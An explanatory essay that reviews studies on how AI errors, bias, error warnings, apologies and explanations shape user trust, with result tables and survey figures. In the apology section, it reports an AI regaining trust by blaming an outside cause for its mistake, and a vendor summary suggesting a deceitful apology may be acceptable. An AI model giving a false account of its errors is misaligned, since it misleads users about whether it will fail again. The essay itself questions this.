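Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested whether good training data could protect trust in a system that gave biased results. They showed 430 people a mock system for recognising emotions from photos of faces. Participants first saw a sample of its training data, in which either all or half of the labels were correct, and rated how credible the data were.

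Some participants then saw the system's answers for two White and two Black faces. In the unbiased version it got all four right. In the biased version it got both White faces right and both Black faces wrong. The remaining participants saw no answers. Chen and Sundar measured what they called cognitive trust, which concerns whether a system is competent and reliable, on a scale from 1 to 7. They estimated these levels of trust for people who found the data more or less credible:

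| View of the training data | No answers | Unbiased answers | Biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credibility | 3.37 | 4.61 | 3.53 |
| High credibility | 5.62 | 5.75 | 3.66 |

Believing that the data were credible made a large difference to trust among people who saw no answers, but seeing the biased system's two mistakes almost eliminated that difference. However, the biased system was also less accurate than the unbiased one, getting half of the faces wrong rather than none. A version that misread one White face and one Black face would have shown how much of the fall in trust was due to bias.

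Participants who found the data credible were more willing to act on the system's answers, even after seeing the biased results. Chen and Sundar worry that this could lead people to rely too much on a faulty system. A company that publishes impressive documentation alongside its errors might therefore keep customers who should stop using its system.

Sundar, Chen and other researchers later ran three experiments with 769 people in total. In one version of the training data, most of the happy faces were white and most of the sad faces were Black. Most participants did not notice bias in the data, though they were more likely to notice it from biased results. People without technical training may therefore learn more from a system's published errors than from its published data.

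### When the error happens and how bad it seems

Two systems with the same error rate can leave different impressions. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch an AI system classify 14 images, either to spot military threats or to protect children on social media. For most participants, the system made one false alarm, either serious or minor, which came first, last or at a random point.

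The timing and severity of the error both affected trust, even though the system was right about 13 of the 14 images in every case. Timing mattered especially in the social media setting. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by making sure a demonstration ends well. A company might similarly publish an error report just before a series of favourable announcements. With about 23 people in each of its 16 groups, the experiment is better evidence that timing can matter than of how much it matters. Earlier studies with robots had conflicting results on whether early or late errors damage trust more.

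Mueller and colleagues compared technical errors, such as booking a medical appointment at the wrong time, with social errors, which break a social norm. Uber's pricing algorithm made a social error in 2017 when it raised fares as people fled a terrorist attack. In the experiments, consumers reacted badly to all severe errors, but minor social errors bothered them less than minor technical ones. The researchers point out that minor social errors could still stigmatise minorities. A mild public reaction is therefore poor evidence that a biased output did little harm.

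### Warning people before they rely on a system

Publishing errors can also protect people who would otherwise trust a system too much. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants with the help of simulated AI models, some of which were biased toward certain races. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was severely biased, they chose the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time. If recruiters ignored that AI after reading a report of its bias, their loss of trust would be an improvement.

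*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a warning would have this effect. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples and decided whether each patient had an invented disease by judging whether the sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI system advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of the same kind. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI so that the researchers could see whether they had picked up its bias.

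In the first experiment, with 175 students, some learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some learned that 80% were correct, and some got no figure. In the third, with 243 people, the warning was only that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of mistakes people made on the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

| | With the AI's advice | After it was switched off |
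|---|---|---|
| First experiment: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third experiment: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Stating the error rate seemed to help more than stating the same fact as an accuracy rate, but that difference may be due to chance. The general warning reduced mistakes with the AI's advice from about 30% to 17% in the second experiment, which had 198 people. It hardly helped in the third, where people who had the warning still made about eight times as many mistakes as people who worked alone. Even after the AI was turned off, they did not do significantly better than people who had no warning.

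In the first experiment, people who knew about the errors did no worse on the samples where the AI was right, as one would hope if their trust was calibrated. But they could easily check the advice by looking at the colours. A doctor who cannot tell which recommendations are wrong might respond to the same warning by ignoring some correct ones.

Telling people where a system fails should be more useful than telling them that it sometimes fails. The researchers could have warned people that the AI was unreliable when the two colours were nearly balanced, though they did not test such a warning. It would be like telling self-employed people that the benefits app is wrong for them 30% of the time.

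### Reminding people that humans are biased too

People defending a faulty system often reply that humans make mistakes too. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes an experiment with 11,000 people in eight European countries on how this reply affects opinion. Participants rated how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters in public-sector hiring. Half rated the humans first and half the AI.

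People who had just considered human recruiters viewed AI more favourably. Those who had considered AI first became more critical of human recruiters, although nothing about either kind of recruiter had changed. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns that people who want the public to accept AI may emphasise human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair. He thinks trust should rest on how well the system performs.

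Comparing the system's errors with those of human staff is legitimate, and the benefits example could not be solved without it, but the comparison should rest on measurements. If an error report shows that the system wrongly refused 3% of applicants and staff wrongly refused 5% of the same applicants, readers have a reason to prefer the system. A report that only mentions human prejudice may have a similar effect on their opinion without giving them that reason.

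### Apologies and explanations after an error

Organisations that admit an error usually apologise for it. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a vendor's summary of research, describes two experiments in which people got advice from an AI or a human expert on tasks such as estimating a weight. The adviser gave some accurate advice, then made an obvious mistake and, in most cases, apologised. The weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards a recommendation, then fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert.

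A simple apology from the AI did not significantly repair trust. People estimating weights went back to relying on the AI more when it blamed an outside cause, such as gaps in the information it had received, than when it admitted its own limits. This gives organisations an incentive to name a false cause, since doing so could regain trust. The summary suggests that a deceitful apology might be acceptable in some situations, such as when it keeps users of a navigation aid calm. O'Neill would presumably object that users need to know whether the aid will fail again.

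*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) tested routine, empathic and explanatory chatbot apologies with 162 people. They generally preferred explanations, but after a biased answer they favoured apologies that acknowledged how the answer might have made someone feel. Preferring a type of apology doesn't necessarily mean that people would trust the chatbot again.

Researchers at TU Dortmund measured trust and continued use among 261 people after a simulated failure. The AI agents either behaved like a person, for example by apologising, or explained their output. The two approaches restored stated trust about equally, but significantly more people kept using the agent after an explanation. This makes explanations attractive to companies, but whether people were right to keep using the agent depends on whether it was likely to fail again.

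### One product, its maker or AI in general

When a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, people might lose trust in that chatbot, in the company that made it or in AI generally. An isolated fault in one product is little reason to distrust a competitor's. Evidence that a company hid the fault is a good reason to doubt its other products, and a weakness that many systems share is a reason for wider caution.

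Most of the experiments above used a single invented product with no known maker, so they provide little evidence about wider effects. In research published in 2023, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung found that people were more inclined to generalise a mistake from one government AI system to another than from one human official to another. They called this algorithmic transference. An honest agency may therefore lose trust because of another agency's errors, and an agency that publishes its own errors may reduce trust in others that did nothing wrong.

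Surveys taken before and after a real failure would be more convincing, but there are few good ones. The closest are from AAA, the American motoring association, which regularly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In late 2017, 63% said yes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla driver using the company's Autopilot software died in a crash in California. The next month, 73% said yes. The figure was still 71% in January 2019.

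The crashes plausibly explain the increase, which seems to have lasted at least nine months. But the figure had changed more during 2017, when it fell 15 points from 78% early in the year without any comparable event. AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, so its surveys cannot show whether people distrusted Uber more than its competitors. They also cannot show whether people's fear matched the actual risk.

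There is even less evidence about trust in makers, or about what happens when a company publishes an error that nobody else had found. If a fault became public during a survey, researchers could compare people interviewed just before the news with people interviewed just after. They would need to ask separately about trust in the product, its maker and AI in general, and to ask again some months later. They would also need to know the product's error rate to judge whether trust had fallen too far.
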